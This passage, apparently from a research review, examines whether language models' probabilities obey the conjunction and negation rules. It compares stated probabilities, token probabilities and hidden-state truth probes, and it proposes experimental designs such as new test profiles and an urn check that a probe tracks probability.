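Two ways of reading probabilities from the same model can even be wrong in opposite directions. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, the model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 160 items. In 100 items, the model read two sentences and judged whether the first makes the second definitely true, definitely false, or neither. The other 60 asked what a medical study's results supported. Each item had three possible labels, and exactly one applied. For each label, the researchers asked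 whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not. This gave 480 pairs of probabilities, and each pair should add up to 1.

| Measure | Qwen, token probability | Qwen, stated probability | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.293 | 0.122 | 0.064 |
| Average of the sum minus 1 | −0.264 | +0.054 | +0.054 |
| Pairs with both statements rejected | 196 | 10 | 1 |
| Pairs with both statements accepted | 4 | 47 | 31 |

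Judged by its token probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 41 percent of pairs. For the label "entailment", which means that the first sentence makes the second true, it gave an average probability of 0.11 that the label applied and 0.42 that it didn't. The word "not" doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the average error rose to 0.343 when Li and colleagues described the same event as "either" of the other two labels applying.

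Qwen's stated probabilities look more coherent partly because they are coarse. The values 0.95 and 0.05 made up 70 percent of them. A pair with one of each adds up to exactly 1, but a pair with two answers of 0.95 adds up to 1.90. The sums of the stated probabilities therefore differed from 1 by more than 0.1 in 12 percent of pairs, compared with 19 percent for Jev, but their average error was almost twice as large as Jev's.

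The study also tested a rule that closely resembles the conjunction rule. Because only one label can apply, "the label is entailment" can't be more probable than "the label is not neutral". Qwen's token probabilities broke this rule by more than 0.05 in 14.5 percent of checks, and Jev did so in 8.4 percent. A readout can therefore fail badly on negation and still satisfy this rule most of the time.

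#### Measuring the noise floor

Jev gives slightly different answers to identical requests, so even a coherent model with this much random variation would give a result slightly above or below 1. Li and colleagues call the expected size of this error the noise floor, and they estimated it by asking Jev every question twice.

Suppose Jev first gives a statement 0.70 and its negation 0.34, and then gives them 0.68 and 0.33. The sums, 1.04 and 1.01, differ by 0.03. Because both sums contain random error, their difference is on average √2 times as large as the error in either one. Dividing 0.03 by √2 gives about 0.021, and the noise floor is the average of this number over all pairs. Jev's noise floor was 0.013, about a fifth of its actual error of 0.064. For Qwen's token probabilities, the floor was 0.006 on the 20 repeated items, compared with an error of 0.293 on the full set.

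But this method only measures variation between identical requests, and a model may also react to wording that should make no difference. Jev's probabilities for "not this label" and "either of the other two" differed by 0.060 on average, although the two phrases describe the same event. That is nearly as large as its error on negation, so much of Jev's apparent incoherence could be sensitivity to wording. The same difference was 0.106 for Qwen's token probabilities, which is too small to explain most of their error. A good noise floor for an experiment on conjunctions would include several wordings of each statement as well as repeated requests.

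#### Controlling for confidence

A model that usually answers close to 0 or 1 can look more coherent because its errors tend to be small in percentage points. Jev's average error was 0.142 when its probability for the statement was between 0.3 and 0.7, but only 0.018 when it was below 0.1 or above 0.9. Comparing the average errors of a confident model and a cautious one could therefore be misleading.

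To address this, Li and colleagues kept only the 253 pairs in which Jev and Qwen gave the statement probabilities within 0.10 of each other. Jev's error fell to 0.028, while Qwen's was still 0.257 with token probabilities. Jev was also more coherent when they compared errors on the log-odds scale, which gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. For example, going from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the odds.

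Qwen's errors were about as large when it was confident as when it was not. Its token probabilities often implied that a label almost certainly did not apply, yet did not support the statement that the label did not apply. This suggests a problem with using token probabilities to read the model's belief in negative statements, since errors caused by real uncertainty about the label should be smaller when the model is confident. Step-by-step reasoning might have improved Qwen's answers, but the researchers had turned it off.

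### When a tie counts as an error

Studies of coherence also differ in how they treat equal scores. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) wrote narrower, broader and negated versions of 517 uncertain claims, such as the claim that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ. A narrower claim works like a conjunction because it adds a condition to the original. When GPT-4o stated its probabilities, it gave the narrower claim a lower probability in only 66 percent of cases.

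The other 34 percent may include ties, which the conjunction rule allows. Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures, on the grounds that the extra condition always lowers the probability at least a little. A model that writes round numbers will produce many ties, which make it look coherent in a test that accepts them but incoherent in this one.

Another of their readouts supports this explanation. Instead of using only the number the model wrote, they averaged its five most likely numbers, weighted by token probability, which gives values such as 94.2 that rarely tie. GPT-4o's score rose from 66 to 76 percent on narrower claims and from 74 to 83 percent on broader ones. Its results for negation, where ties don't matter, hardly changed. The probabilities it gave a claim and its negation added up to more than 10 points above or below 100 percent in 58 percent of cases, compared with 59 percent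 before.

Newer models rarely fail a direct check of the conjunction rule. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models violated the rule on 0 to 10 percent of 50 English items, and Claude Opus 4.6 violated it on none. The same five models failed about 30 percent of the time on another check, which tests whether a probability moves the right way as a cause gets stronger.

### The rest of the prompt

Even the same readout can give different results depending on what else is in the prompt. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models to state probabilities for a stock's return the next day. They sorted possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events these ranges can form, such as a return in one range or in either of two. They then calculated the largest profit, per dollar of total stakes, that a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against the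 answers.

For the conjunction rule alone, this profit is half the excess. In Ann's bets on Linda, the excess of 0.15 guaranteed the bookmaker 15 dollars on two 100-dollar tickets, or 7.5 cents per dollar. The smallest adjustment that would make Ann coherent is also 0.075, which moves her credences of 0.10 and 0.25 to 0.175. The measure summarizes every rule that links a set of events, including the conjunction rule.

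The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, asking about all 14 events in one prompt reduced the profit almost to zero. Adding an irrelevant remark could increase the profit about tenfold. The most harmful remarks were that the user felt optimistic and that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%", but even a mention of having had coffee that morning made the answers significantly less coherent.

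Random variation explains little of this. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same number all five times for 95 percent of questions, so averaging its answers helped only slightly. Unlike GPT-OSS-120B, Jev had the same average error, 0.064, whether Li and colleagues asked the ten questions about an item separately or in one request. Jev produces all its outputs at once, which may prevent it from adjusting one answer to fit another.

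### Predicting the next word

In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested models that had learned only to predict text, using the probability of the next word as the measure of belief. These probabilities are hard to interpret as credences because many words can truthfully complete the same sentence. For example, a small model gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055 after "A computer is not an", although the completed sentence is true. Richardson and colleagues therefore raised the scores by an amount that depended on the number of plausible continuations.

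One test used pairs such as "A golden retriever is a dog" and "A golden retriever is a mammal". Every dog is a mammal, so the second statement must be at least as probable as the first. The smallest Gemma 3 model gave the broader word the higher score in 65 percent of pairs, but the largest did so in only 30 percent.

Richardson and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean larger models are worse at reasoning. Both words complete the same sentence, so the correction raises their scores together and can't change which one is higher. The order depends entirely on which word the model gives a higher probability of coming next. People are more likely to call a golden retriever a dog than a mammal, and a larger model may simply have learned this better, so an improvement at predicting text can look like a loss of coherence.

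### Decisions as another readout

Experimenters can also compare a stated probability with what the model does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and for a medical decision about the same patient in another. If the stated probability reflects all the model's relevant information about the diagnosis, adding the model's decision should not improve predictions of the true diagnosis. It did improve them, though only slightly for the strongest models, so the stated probabilities had left something out. An incoherent set of stated probabilities might therefore be an incomplete report of the information the model uses.

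### Calibration and coherence

A readout can be perfectly calibrated and still incoherent. Matta and colleagues give the example of a model that reports a confidence of 0.6 for every answer. If 60 percent of its answers are right, it is perfectly calibrated. But it also gives 0.6 to each of two incompatible answers, for a total of 1.2, when the total can't exceed 1. Conversely, someone's credences about Linda can be coherent but far too high.

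Coherence and calibration overlap. In Li and colleagues' experiment, exactly one of three labels applied, so a coherent model's probabilities for the labels would average one-third. Jev's averaged 0.380, which is both incoherent and badly calibrated. Fixing an incoherence can also improve calibration. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* describes a method that divides a model's stated confidence in a claim by its total confidence in that claim and several rivals, which corrects for a model that gives high confidence to all of them.

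A model can be coherent and calibrated even if its answers contain no information about any particular item. In Li and colleagues' experiment, this would be true of a model that assigned a probability of one-third to every label and two-thirds to every negation.

Measuring calibration also requires knowing which statements turned out to be true, which measuring coherence does not. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about stock returns on a single day ten years ahead, and found that a bookmaker could guarantee a profit of about 0.8 cents per dollar against its forecasts. Nobody can check the calibration of those forecasts until 2035.

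## What have probes of internal states shown about conjunctions?

Researchers know much less about how probe scores behave on conjunctions than about how a model's stated probabilities, token probabilities and sampled answers do. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that uses a probe to score pairs like the two bank-teller statements about Linda and counts how often the longer statement scores higher. The direct tests of coherence in Li and colleagues' review of earlier work all use stated or token probabilities.

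Related experiments give partial answers. Some tested whether truth probes still work on sentences with "and", and others tested whether probes track truth or only plausibility. A study of sentences of the form "Given x, P" tested another form of the conjunction rule.

### Sentences with "not", "and" and "or"

Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements, such as "The salmon is a fish", and tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions of the same facts. The statements covered six topics: animals, cities, chemical symbols, inventors, Spanish words and general science. The training set included negated statements but none with "and" or "or". On Llama-3.1-8B, three linear probes and a small neural network all did better than chance on both kinds of compound sentence. They did noticeably better on conjunctions than on disjunctions in three topics. Probes also worked on compound sentences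 in Mistral-7B, a model from another company. Across eight Llama models, they worked better in the more capable ones.

"Better than chance" here means an AUROC above 0.5. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true sentence scores above a randomly chosen false one. For conjunctions, 0.5 is easy to exceed. Suppose that each part of a conjunction is true half the time, independently of the other. A probe that perfectly detected the truth of the second part, and nothing else, would have an AUROC of 0.83, because the second part is true in only a third of the false conjunctions. Probes could plausibly work this way, since most read the final token, which comes just after the second part. A probe that averaged the truth of the two parts would have a perfect AUROC, but it would break the conjunction rule whenever one part was true and the other false.

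Earlier probes had trouble with negation. In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes on negated versions of factual statements. Accuracy fell from over 80 percent on the simple statements to between 40 and 60 percent on the negated ones, which is about chance, so the probes had not learned to detect truth in general.

Bao and colleagues argue that the weakness was in the models rather than the probes. They trained probes only on affirmative statements, tested them on the negated versions, and counted the topics with an AUROC above 0.5.

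| Model | Topics on which probes generalized to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The zero out of six for Llama-2-7B suggests that the scores tended to rank false negated statements above true ones. Scores with no information about negated statements should have had an AUROC above 0.5 on about half of the topics by chance. The reversed ranking would happen if the probe responded to whether the words in a statement belong together, since "Paris" and "France" also belong together in the false statement "Paris is not in France".

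Bao and colleagues also checked that the probes were not creating the pattern themselves. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained the same probes on statements about animals. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real model. Whatever the probes detect must therefore come from the model's training, but this check doesn't show whether it is truth or something that usually goes with truth.

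### Truth or plausibility?

True statements are usually more plausible than false ones, and people are more likely to write them. A probe could therefore separate true statements from false ones by detecting only plausibility.

Marks and Tegmark tested one version of this worry by training probes to distinguish likely text from unlikely text, using passages that weren't true or false statements. If a truth probe only detects likely text, these probes should separate true statements from false ones equally well. But they did worse than chance where likelihood was a poor guide to truth, as it is for many negated statements, so a direction for likely text is not the same as a direction for truth.

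*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion with evidence from grammar. A probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the probability the model gives each sentence as text, and the probe's scores correlated only moderately with that probability. So a probe can pick up information that text probability misses, although grammar is a different property from truth.

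The Linda problem also requires separating how likely a statement is as text from how well it fits a description. The longer statement about Linda is less likely than the shorter one, both as a claim and as text, but it fits her description better. A probe could pass every test that separates truth from text likelihood and still score the longer statement higher because it fits better. To rule that out, experimenters would need statements that fit a description well but are probably false, and others that fit it badly but are probably true.

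Bao and colleagues tested a probe on answers that Llama-3.1-8B wrote itself. The model answered each trivia question 20 times, and 55 percent of the answers were right. The probe accepted 80 percent of the answers, and 64 percent of those were right, which implies that only about 20 percent of the rejected answers were right. Since the model generated all of these answers, none was extremely improbable under the model, yet the probe still rejected many of the wrong ones. This doesn't fully rule out that the probe tracks likelihood, because the answers a model gives most often are also more likely to be right.

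Bao and colleagues suspect that their probes detect an overlap between objective truth and what people widely accept. This hardly matters on most factual questions, but it would matter a great deal on the Linda problem, where most people accept the wrong answer. A probe that partly tracked popular opinion could violate the conjunction rule there even if the model also had a coherent estimate elsewhere in its hidden states.

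### How close has anyone come to testing the rule?

*CogBias* (2026) examined hidden states in connection with cognitive biases, but did not test the conjunction fallacy. It separated the hidden states for prompts that encourage a heuristic from those for prompts that discourage it. The two kinds of prompt are worded differently, so we should expect their hidden states to differ, and the difference doesn't show that a model represents a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts.

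Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, set out to measure coherence, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four proposed criteria for belief. They trained linear probes on hidden states and on the outputs of single attention heads, a layer's parallel attention units. Large models represented truth well, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did, but coherence was only "moderate". They measured coherence with calibrated probes and by testing probes on datasets outside their training data. A probe could do well on both measures and still score a conjunction above one of its parts, so we can't infer from the "moderate" result how often the conjunction rule fails.

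Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) came closer in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, which tested whether a model's belief in one statement survives when the model considers it alongside others. They used 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and statements about city locations, the medical uses of drugs and word definitions.

Dies and colleagues' probe gives each statement three scores, for "true", "false" and "neither", which add up to 1. A statement counts as a belief if "true" has the highest score and as a disbelief if "false" does. They paired each belief P with every other statement x that the model did not disbelieve, which gave roughly 700,000 to a million sentences of the form "Given x, P" per model and topic. They then scored these sentences with a second probe.

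#### A conjunction in disguise

"Given x, P" doesn't look like a conjunction, but the labels make it behave like one. Dies and colleagues labelled their training sentences by these rules:

- "Given x, P" is true when P is true and x is not false.
- It is false when P is false and x is not false.
- Otherwise it is neither.

If "Given x, P" is true, P must be true, so in a coherent set of scores "Given x, P" can't have a higher "true" score than P. This is the conjunction rule applied to P and "x is not false". The "false" score of "Given x, P" can't be higher than P's either, because "Given x, P" can only be false if P is false.

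Suppose that P is "The city of Surat is located in India", with scores of 0.95 for true, 0.02 for false and 0.03 for neither. If "Given x, P" has scores of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, the "true" scores satisfy the rule, since 0.90 is below 0.95, but the "false" scores violate it, since 0.06 exceeds 0.02 by 0.04.

Dies and colleagues report how often each rule failed and by how much. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest value among the 12 models, and the average excess is calculated only from the pairs that broke the rule.

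| Topic | Pairs that broke the rule for "true" | Average excess | Pairs that broke the rule for "false" | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2.4–9.0% | 0.027–0.107 | 62.5–93.9% | 0.035–0.159 |
| Medical uses | 2.1–13.4% | 0.082–0.103 | 45.4–75.8% | 0.054–0.184 |
| Word definitions | 2.7–8.2% | 0.082–0.109 | 64.1–87.2% | 0.097–0.164 |

These probes are fairly coherent on their "true" scores, but their "false" scores break the conjunction rule most of the time. The difference is probably due in large part to how the pairs were chosen. Every P in the experiment is a belief, so its "true" score is usually high and its "false" score is usually close to zero. A "true" score of 0.97 can't rise by more than 0.03, while a "false" score of 0.01 is almost bound to rise. Dies and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the "false" scores. Neither set of scores shows what would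 happen to a statement with a middling score, and none of the statements resembles "Linda is a bank teller", which most people consider unlikely.

The probes' training may also have hidden some violations. The examples for the second probe included equal numbers of all nine combinations of true, false and neither for x and P. Only two of these combinations make "Given x, P" true under the labelling rules, so 22 percent of the examples were true, compared with 38 percent of the simple statements about cities. Calibration adjusts a probe's scores to how common each label is in its examples. The second probe should therefore give lower "true" scores in doubtful cases and so be less likely to break the rule for "true". The share of false examples was also lower for the second probe, so this can't explain why so many pairs broke the rule for "false".

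#### How large are the errors?

The labels imply four inequalities, including the two in the table. In every model and topic, at most 0.21 percent of pairs satisfied all four. But Dies and colleagues calculated the smallest change that would make each set of scores coherent. For a typical model, it was about 1.5 percentage points per score for cities, 5.2 for medical uses and 6.2 for word definitions. They conclude that the scores are approximately coherent.

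Errors of this size matter most for low scores, the ones someone would care about when using a probe to watch for unlikely but dangerous possibilities.

Some of the incoherence may also come from the measurement. Two separately trained probes scored P and "Given x, P", so a violation could reflect a difference between the probes rather than in the model's hidden states. Using the same probe for both sentences would avoid this, but the study's main probe would then be biased toward conjunctions, because it scores every token and keeps the highest score. In "A and B", the tokens of A come first and have the same hidden states as when A stands alone. Apart from the effect of the closing tokens, adding "and B" could only raise the raw score, whatever B is. A probe that uses only the final token doesn't have this bias. Dies and colleagues repeated their analysis with a probe of that kind and found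 similar distances from coherence, but a simpler probe, based on differences between average hidden states, was further from coherence.

#### Plain conjunctions

Dies and colleagues also trained a probe on ordinary conjunctions of the form "x and P". It gives nine scores, one for each combination of true, false and neither for the two parts. One is the score for both parts being true, which a test of the conjunction rule needs. The researchers used the nine scores to calculate conditional probabilities, and did not report how often the score for both parts being true exceeded the first probe's score for P alone.

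An experimenter who tried this comparison would have to take the score for P from a separate probe. If both numbers came from the nine scores, the score for P being true would be the sum of three of them, including the score for both parts being true. The rule would then always hold because of the arithmetic, as it does when the shares of sampled answers add up to 1.

Dies and colleagues also got different probabilities when they trained another probe on "P and x" instead of "x and P", although the two sentences mean the same thing. The model produces different hidden states for the two orders, and nothing in training requires a probe to score them equally. A test of the conjunction rule could include the difference between the two orders in its noise floor. If a conjunction's probability exceeded that of one of its parts by no more than this difference, the excess would be weak evidence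 of a fallacy.

### Scores that change with the context

The "Given x, P" scores also show how much an unrelated statement can affect a probe. Dies and colleagues counted how often P's "true" score stayed above the lowest "true" score that any belief had on its own. For a typical model, P stayed above this threshold in 88 percent of pairs about cities, 74 percent about word definitions and 71 percent about medical uses. Most pairs combine unrelated facts, such as the locations of two cities. A coherent person who believed P and didn't disbelieve x would rarely change their mind about P on hearing x, so most of the drops below the threshold look like errors.

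The drops seem somewhat related to how models behave. Dies and colleagues matched beliefs that had nearly the same "true" score but differed in how often they stayed above the threshold. They then asked the model about each statement and challenged its answer three times, for example by asking whether it was sure. The model's confidence in its first answer changed more for the less stable belief in 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic. The evidence for most individual combinations is weak, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference lay entirely above zero in only 11.

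*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten et al., 2024) studied context more directly by putting a premise before the probed statement. A relevant premise should affect the probe's score, but an unrelated or corrupted one should not. The probes generally responded to context, but unrelated or corrupted premises often changed the scores too.

Schouten and colleagues also had to decide how replacing a premise with its negation should affect the score of a statement that depends on it. The score should change if the model accepts the prompt as true, but not if the model relies on its own estimate of whether the premise is true. They measured errors against both standards, and no probe can have zero errors on both. An experimenter who calls a probe's response to context a mistake has assumed the second standard.

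Context creates a particular problem for conjunctions, because the first part of a conjunction is context for the second. At the end of "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement", a probe may mainly reflect the probability that Linda is active in the movement given that she is a bank teller, which is P(B given A) rather than P(A and B). If a model's credence were 1 percent that Linda is a bank teller, and 60 percent that she is active in the movement if she is one, a probe that tracked these credences perfectly would score "Linda is a bank teller" at 0.01 and the conjunction at 0.60. The scores would look like a large conjunction fallacy even though the model's credences were coherent.

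An experimenter could check for this by varying the first part. "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" should score far lower than "Linda is a woman and is active in the feminist movement", because its first part is much less likely. If the two scores are almost the same, the first part probably has little effect on the probe's score. Reversing the order of the parts would also help, since the final token would then follow "bank teller".

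### Statements that are neither true nor false

Most truth probes have only two classes, so they must divide their score between "true" and "false" even when a statement has no known answer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third class for such statements, which Dies and colleagues later used. Their examples are statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". A program generated the names by imitating the spelling of real ones, and the researchers removed any that matched a real place, drug or word.

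The truth of "Linda is a bank teller" is also unknown, but the sentence uses ordinary words and could easily be true of someone. A probe that learned the third class from invented names may respond more to unfamiliar words than to missing information. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that invented names are only one case in which a model might suspend judgment.

When a probe has a third class, "neither", researchers must also choose which number to treat as the probability. They can use the "true" score as it is, or exclude "neither" by dividing the "true" score by the sum of the "true" and "false" scores. Whether a probe breaks the conjunction rule can depend on this choice, as these invented scores show.

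| Statement | True | False | Neither | True as a share of true and false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linda is a bank teller | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Linda is a feminist bank teller | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The "true" scores satisfy the conjunction rule, since 0.15 is below 0.20. The rule doesn't apply to the shares, because each share is a probability conditional on its own statement having an answer, and the two conditions are different. The conjunction's higher share after "neither" is dropped, 0.75 against 0.67, is therefore not a conjunction fallacy.

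Dies and colleagues used both methods. The results were fairly similar for which beliefs were more stable than others, with median correlations between 0.71 and 0.81, but they differed in how stable the beliefs appeared. Without "neither," nearly every belief looked almost perfectly stable.

### Training a probe to be coherent

All the truth probes described so far learn from statements that someone has labelled. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe without labels by using a law of probability instead. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes pairs made up of a statement S and its negation, and adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible:

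loss = [p(S) − (1 − p(not S))]² + [min(p(S), p(not S))]²

The first term measures coherence. It is zero when the two scores add up to 1 and grows as their sum moves away from 1. A probe could make this term zero by scoring everything 0.5, so the second term penalizes the smaller of the two scores. Together, the two terms push one score towards 0 and the other towards 1.

For scores of 0.7 and 0.2, the first term is (0.7 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. Two scores of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. Before training, Burns and colleagues also subtract the average hidden state of each side of the pairs, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting which side contains the negation.

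The second term penalizes uncertainty, even when the credences are coherent. Someone who is 60 percent sure of a statement and 40 percent sure of its negation is coherent, but the loss for those scores is 0.16. Because training pushes the probe's scores toward 0 or 1, a middling score is hard to interpret as a degree of belief.

#### Adding conjunctions

The same approach extends to larger sets of events. Since P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B), one could add a term for each pair of statements:

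[p(A) − p(A and B) − p(A and not B)]²

If this term is zero, the conjunction rule holds for A. With scores of 0.10 for "bank teller", 0.25 for "feminist bank teller" and 0.05 for a bank teller who isn't a feminist, the term is (0.10 − (0.25 + 0.05))² = 0.04. The rule also requires the conjunction to score no higher than B, which a matching term for B would cover.

This would also fix a weakness of the original loss, which doesn't distinguish true from false. If we replace every score p with 1 − p, a pair that added up to 1 still does, and its loss doesn't change. A probe trained with the original loss may therefore give high scores to false statements, and someone has to work out which end of the scale means "true". Conjunctions would settle this, because if a set of scores satisfies the new term, reversing all of them makes the difference in the brackets −1, which gives the reversed probe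 a large loss.

But training a probe for coherence can't guarantee that it has found the model's beliefs. The statements that most people accept could form a coherent set, and so could the statements that are true in a particular novel. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many structures inside a model would pass a test of coherence, even one that covered a wider range of sentences. Training for coherence excludes structures that fail the test, but it doesn't identify which of the remaining ones represents the model's beliefs.

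If researchers train a probe to obey the conjunction rule, its success on similar sentences mostly reflects that training. A probe trained only on statements and their negations would allow a fairer test, because its loss does not involve conjunctions. If its scores still obeyed the rule on new sentences, the coherence would have to come from how the model represents those sentences.

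## What do the human explanations predict for a probe, and how could they be tested?

The explanations for people's conjunction errors involve memories, stereotypes and trains of thought, which a probe lacks because it only multiplies a hidden state by its weights. Several of these explanations still have a counterpart in that arithmetic, so we can predict which conjunctions a probe should score higher than one of their parts if the explanations are right. The predictions below are inferred from how the explanations and the probes work, and nobody has tested them.

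### A probe that averages

Averaging is the easiest account to carry over. The number that a linear probe passes to the sigmoid, w·h + b, is its logit. Suppose the hidden state of "A and B" lies midway between the hidden states of A and B. The conjunction's logit is then

w·(h_A + h_B)/2 + b = ½(w·h_A + b) + ½(w·h_B + b)

so the probe averages the logits of the two parts. Here is an example with invented logits for Tomasz, the birdwatcher from Jhang's experiment.

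| Statement | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: Tomasz drives a long-haul truck | −2 | 0.12 |
| B: Tomasz belongs to a birdwatching club | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| A and B | −0.25 | 0.44 |

The conjunction breaks the rule, with an excess of 0.32. But if Tomasz belongs to the club and doesn't drive a truck, a threshold of 0.5 classifies all three sentences correctly, so an experimenter who measured only accuracy would miss the violation.

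Giving the less likely part more weight doesn't solve the problem. With a weight of 0.72, which roughly fitted people's estimates for mixed pairs, the conjunction has a logit of −1.02 and a score of 0.27, still well above the less likely part's 0.12. If A and B were independent, the correct score would be 0.12 × 0.82, or about 0.10, a logit of about −2.2. No average of −2 and 1.5 can be that low. To obey the rule, the conjunction's hidden state must lie at least as far towards "false" as that of its less likely part.

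An averaging probe would sometimes misclassify a conjunction. If the two parts have logits of −1.5 and 2, the conjunction scores 0.56, so the probe wrongly accepts it. A different threshold can remove these errors, because averaging can still rank every true conjunction above every false one. The probe would still break the conjunction rule on conjunctions with one true part and one false part, which make up about 41 percent of Marks and Tegmark's test set. They made each part true with a probability of 1/√2, or about 0.71, so that both parts would be true half the time.

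Nobody has shown that hidden states combine in this way. Attention computes weighted averages of vectors from earlier tokens, but the rest of each layer can transform the result. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false conjunctions separate in later layers than true and false simple statements do. This could happen because the model first mixes the two parts and only later computes whether both are true, or because it needs more layers for longer sentences.

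### Only the order matters

The conjunction rule limits only which of two scores can be higher, so applying the same strictly increasing function to every score can't create or remove a violation. Such a function can, however, change whether the scores of a statement S and its negation add up to 1.

| Quantity | Original logits | After adding 1 to every logit | After subtracting 4 from every logit |
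|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.002 |
| Score of "A and B" | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Excess | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.012 |
| Score of S plus score of "not S" (logits 1.5 and −1.5) | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.08 |

The violation remains after both changes, but the sum for negation goes from exactly right to badly wrong. The additive identity also depends on the scale. So an experimenter can count violations with an uncalibrated probe, but needs a calibrated one to interpret the size of an excess or test the identity.

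Laubrock (2026) uses similar reasoning about models' answers in *Represented but misread*. Laubrock asked language models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts, and the answers often ranked the texts in reverse of the correct order. A general tendency to answer "human" would affect every text alike, so it couldn't explain the reversal.

Calibration is sure to preserve which of two statements scores higher only if each statement has one raw score and every score goes through the same function. Dies and colleagues calibrated their probe with a function that turns three raw scores, for "true", "false" and "neither", into three probabilities. The probability of "true" depends on all three raw scores, so a different calibration could change which of two statements has the higher one. A safer test would use one probe that gives each statement one raw score, and would not round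 the results.

### What each account predicts

If a probe partly measures how well a statement fits its context, the excess should increase with fit, as representativeness predicts for people. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may represent "close association", such as between Beijing and China, which is a poor guide to truth in negated statements. They found that probes trained on both simple and negated statements did better on other kinds of statement. So if association causes the excess, it should shrink when negated statements are added to the training set.

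Inductive confirmation makes a similar prediction, but an experimenter can measure support without asking anyone for ratings. The probe scores "Tomasz belongs to a birdwatching club" with and without the description of Tomasz, and the difference roughly measures how much the description supports the statement. The excess should grow with that difference. Pairs of events would help separate support from resemblance, because most events have no stereotype to resemble. Jhang wrote 15 such pairs in addition to the descriptions of people. In five pairs one event makes the other more likely, in five it makes the other less likely, and in five the events are independent.

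On the averaging account, a plot of the excess in logits against the gap between the parts' logits should show a straight line through zero, with a slope equal to the weight of the likelier part. In the example above, the logits of A and B are 3.5 apart, and the conjunction's logit is 1.75 above A's, which is half the gap. The frequency of violations would be weaker evidence. Costello and Watts note that people's errors also become more frequent as the gap grows, which fits their noise model too, but equal noise can't make the average excess positive.

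A noise account needs a source of randomness, but a probe gives the same sentence the same score every time, apart from tiny numerical differences. The randomness would have to come from the sentence's wording or the probe's training examples. Violations should then occur in at most about half of the wordings and disappear when the scores are averaged over many wordings. The pull towards 0.5 in the noise model and the Bayesian sampler doesn't change this prediction unless it is stronger for conjunctions than for single statements.

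The additive identity wouldn't settle the matter, because averaging the logits for both "A and B" and "A or B" also comes close to satisfying it (0.12 + 0.82 − 0.44 − 0.44 = 0.06).

Quantum models predict that the order of a conjunction's parts affects its score. If reading the first part works like answering a question, the conjunction should score higher with the more likely part first, as in "Tomasz belongs to a birdwatching club and drives a long-haul truck". A probe that mainly tracks the second part should show the opposite pattern, scoring higher when the sentence ends with the club. Tull and Ozawa's result implies that even the first pattern could be explained without quantum mathematics.

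### Designing the experiment

#### Why settled facts are poor test items

Most probe studies use settled facts, such as the locations of cities. Someone who is certain whether each of two statements is true has a credence of 0 or 1 in each, so the correct credence in the conjunction equals the lower of the two (if one statement is certainly false, so is the conjunction). Even slight random noise would then put the conjunction above that lower credence about half the time. A violation rate near 50 percent on settled facts would therefore be compatible with coherent credences and a little noise. Settled facts also come without a description, so they can't show whether the probe's score depends on how well a statement fits one.

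The test needs statements whose truth is uncertain, such as whether a person described in a few sentences has a certain job. The less likely part of each conjunction should have a probability of perhaps 10 to 40 percent, so that a coherent probability for the conjunction can be clearly lower. Some of Jhang's items may be too improbable, since GPT-6.1 Sol estimated 2 percent for Tomasz.

The disadvantage is that the probe has learned only from settled facts, so its scores may not track probability at all. *Before the Choice* (2026), which studied whether a model represents the options it doesn't choose, lists requirements for this kind of research, including checks that the instrument is sensitive enough and isn't just reconstructing the answer from the text of the prompt. To check a probe, the experimenter could describe an urn with 10, 50 or 90 red balls out of 100 and score "The ball drawn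 from the urn is red". The scores should rise with the number of red balls, even when the prompt instead gives the number that are not red. A probe that merely responded to large numbers would get the order backwards in that second case. If a probe fails this check, its scores for Tomasz are poor evidence about credences.

#### Profiles and statements

The experimenter writes about 200 new profiles and keeps them unpublished until the test is over. The Linda problem is unsuitable because its solution is in the models' training data. With 200 profiles, the standard error of the violation rate is at most 3.5 percentage points. Different versions of the same profile are not independent, so they should count as one observation.

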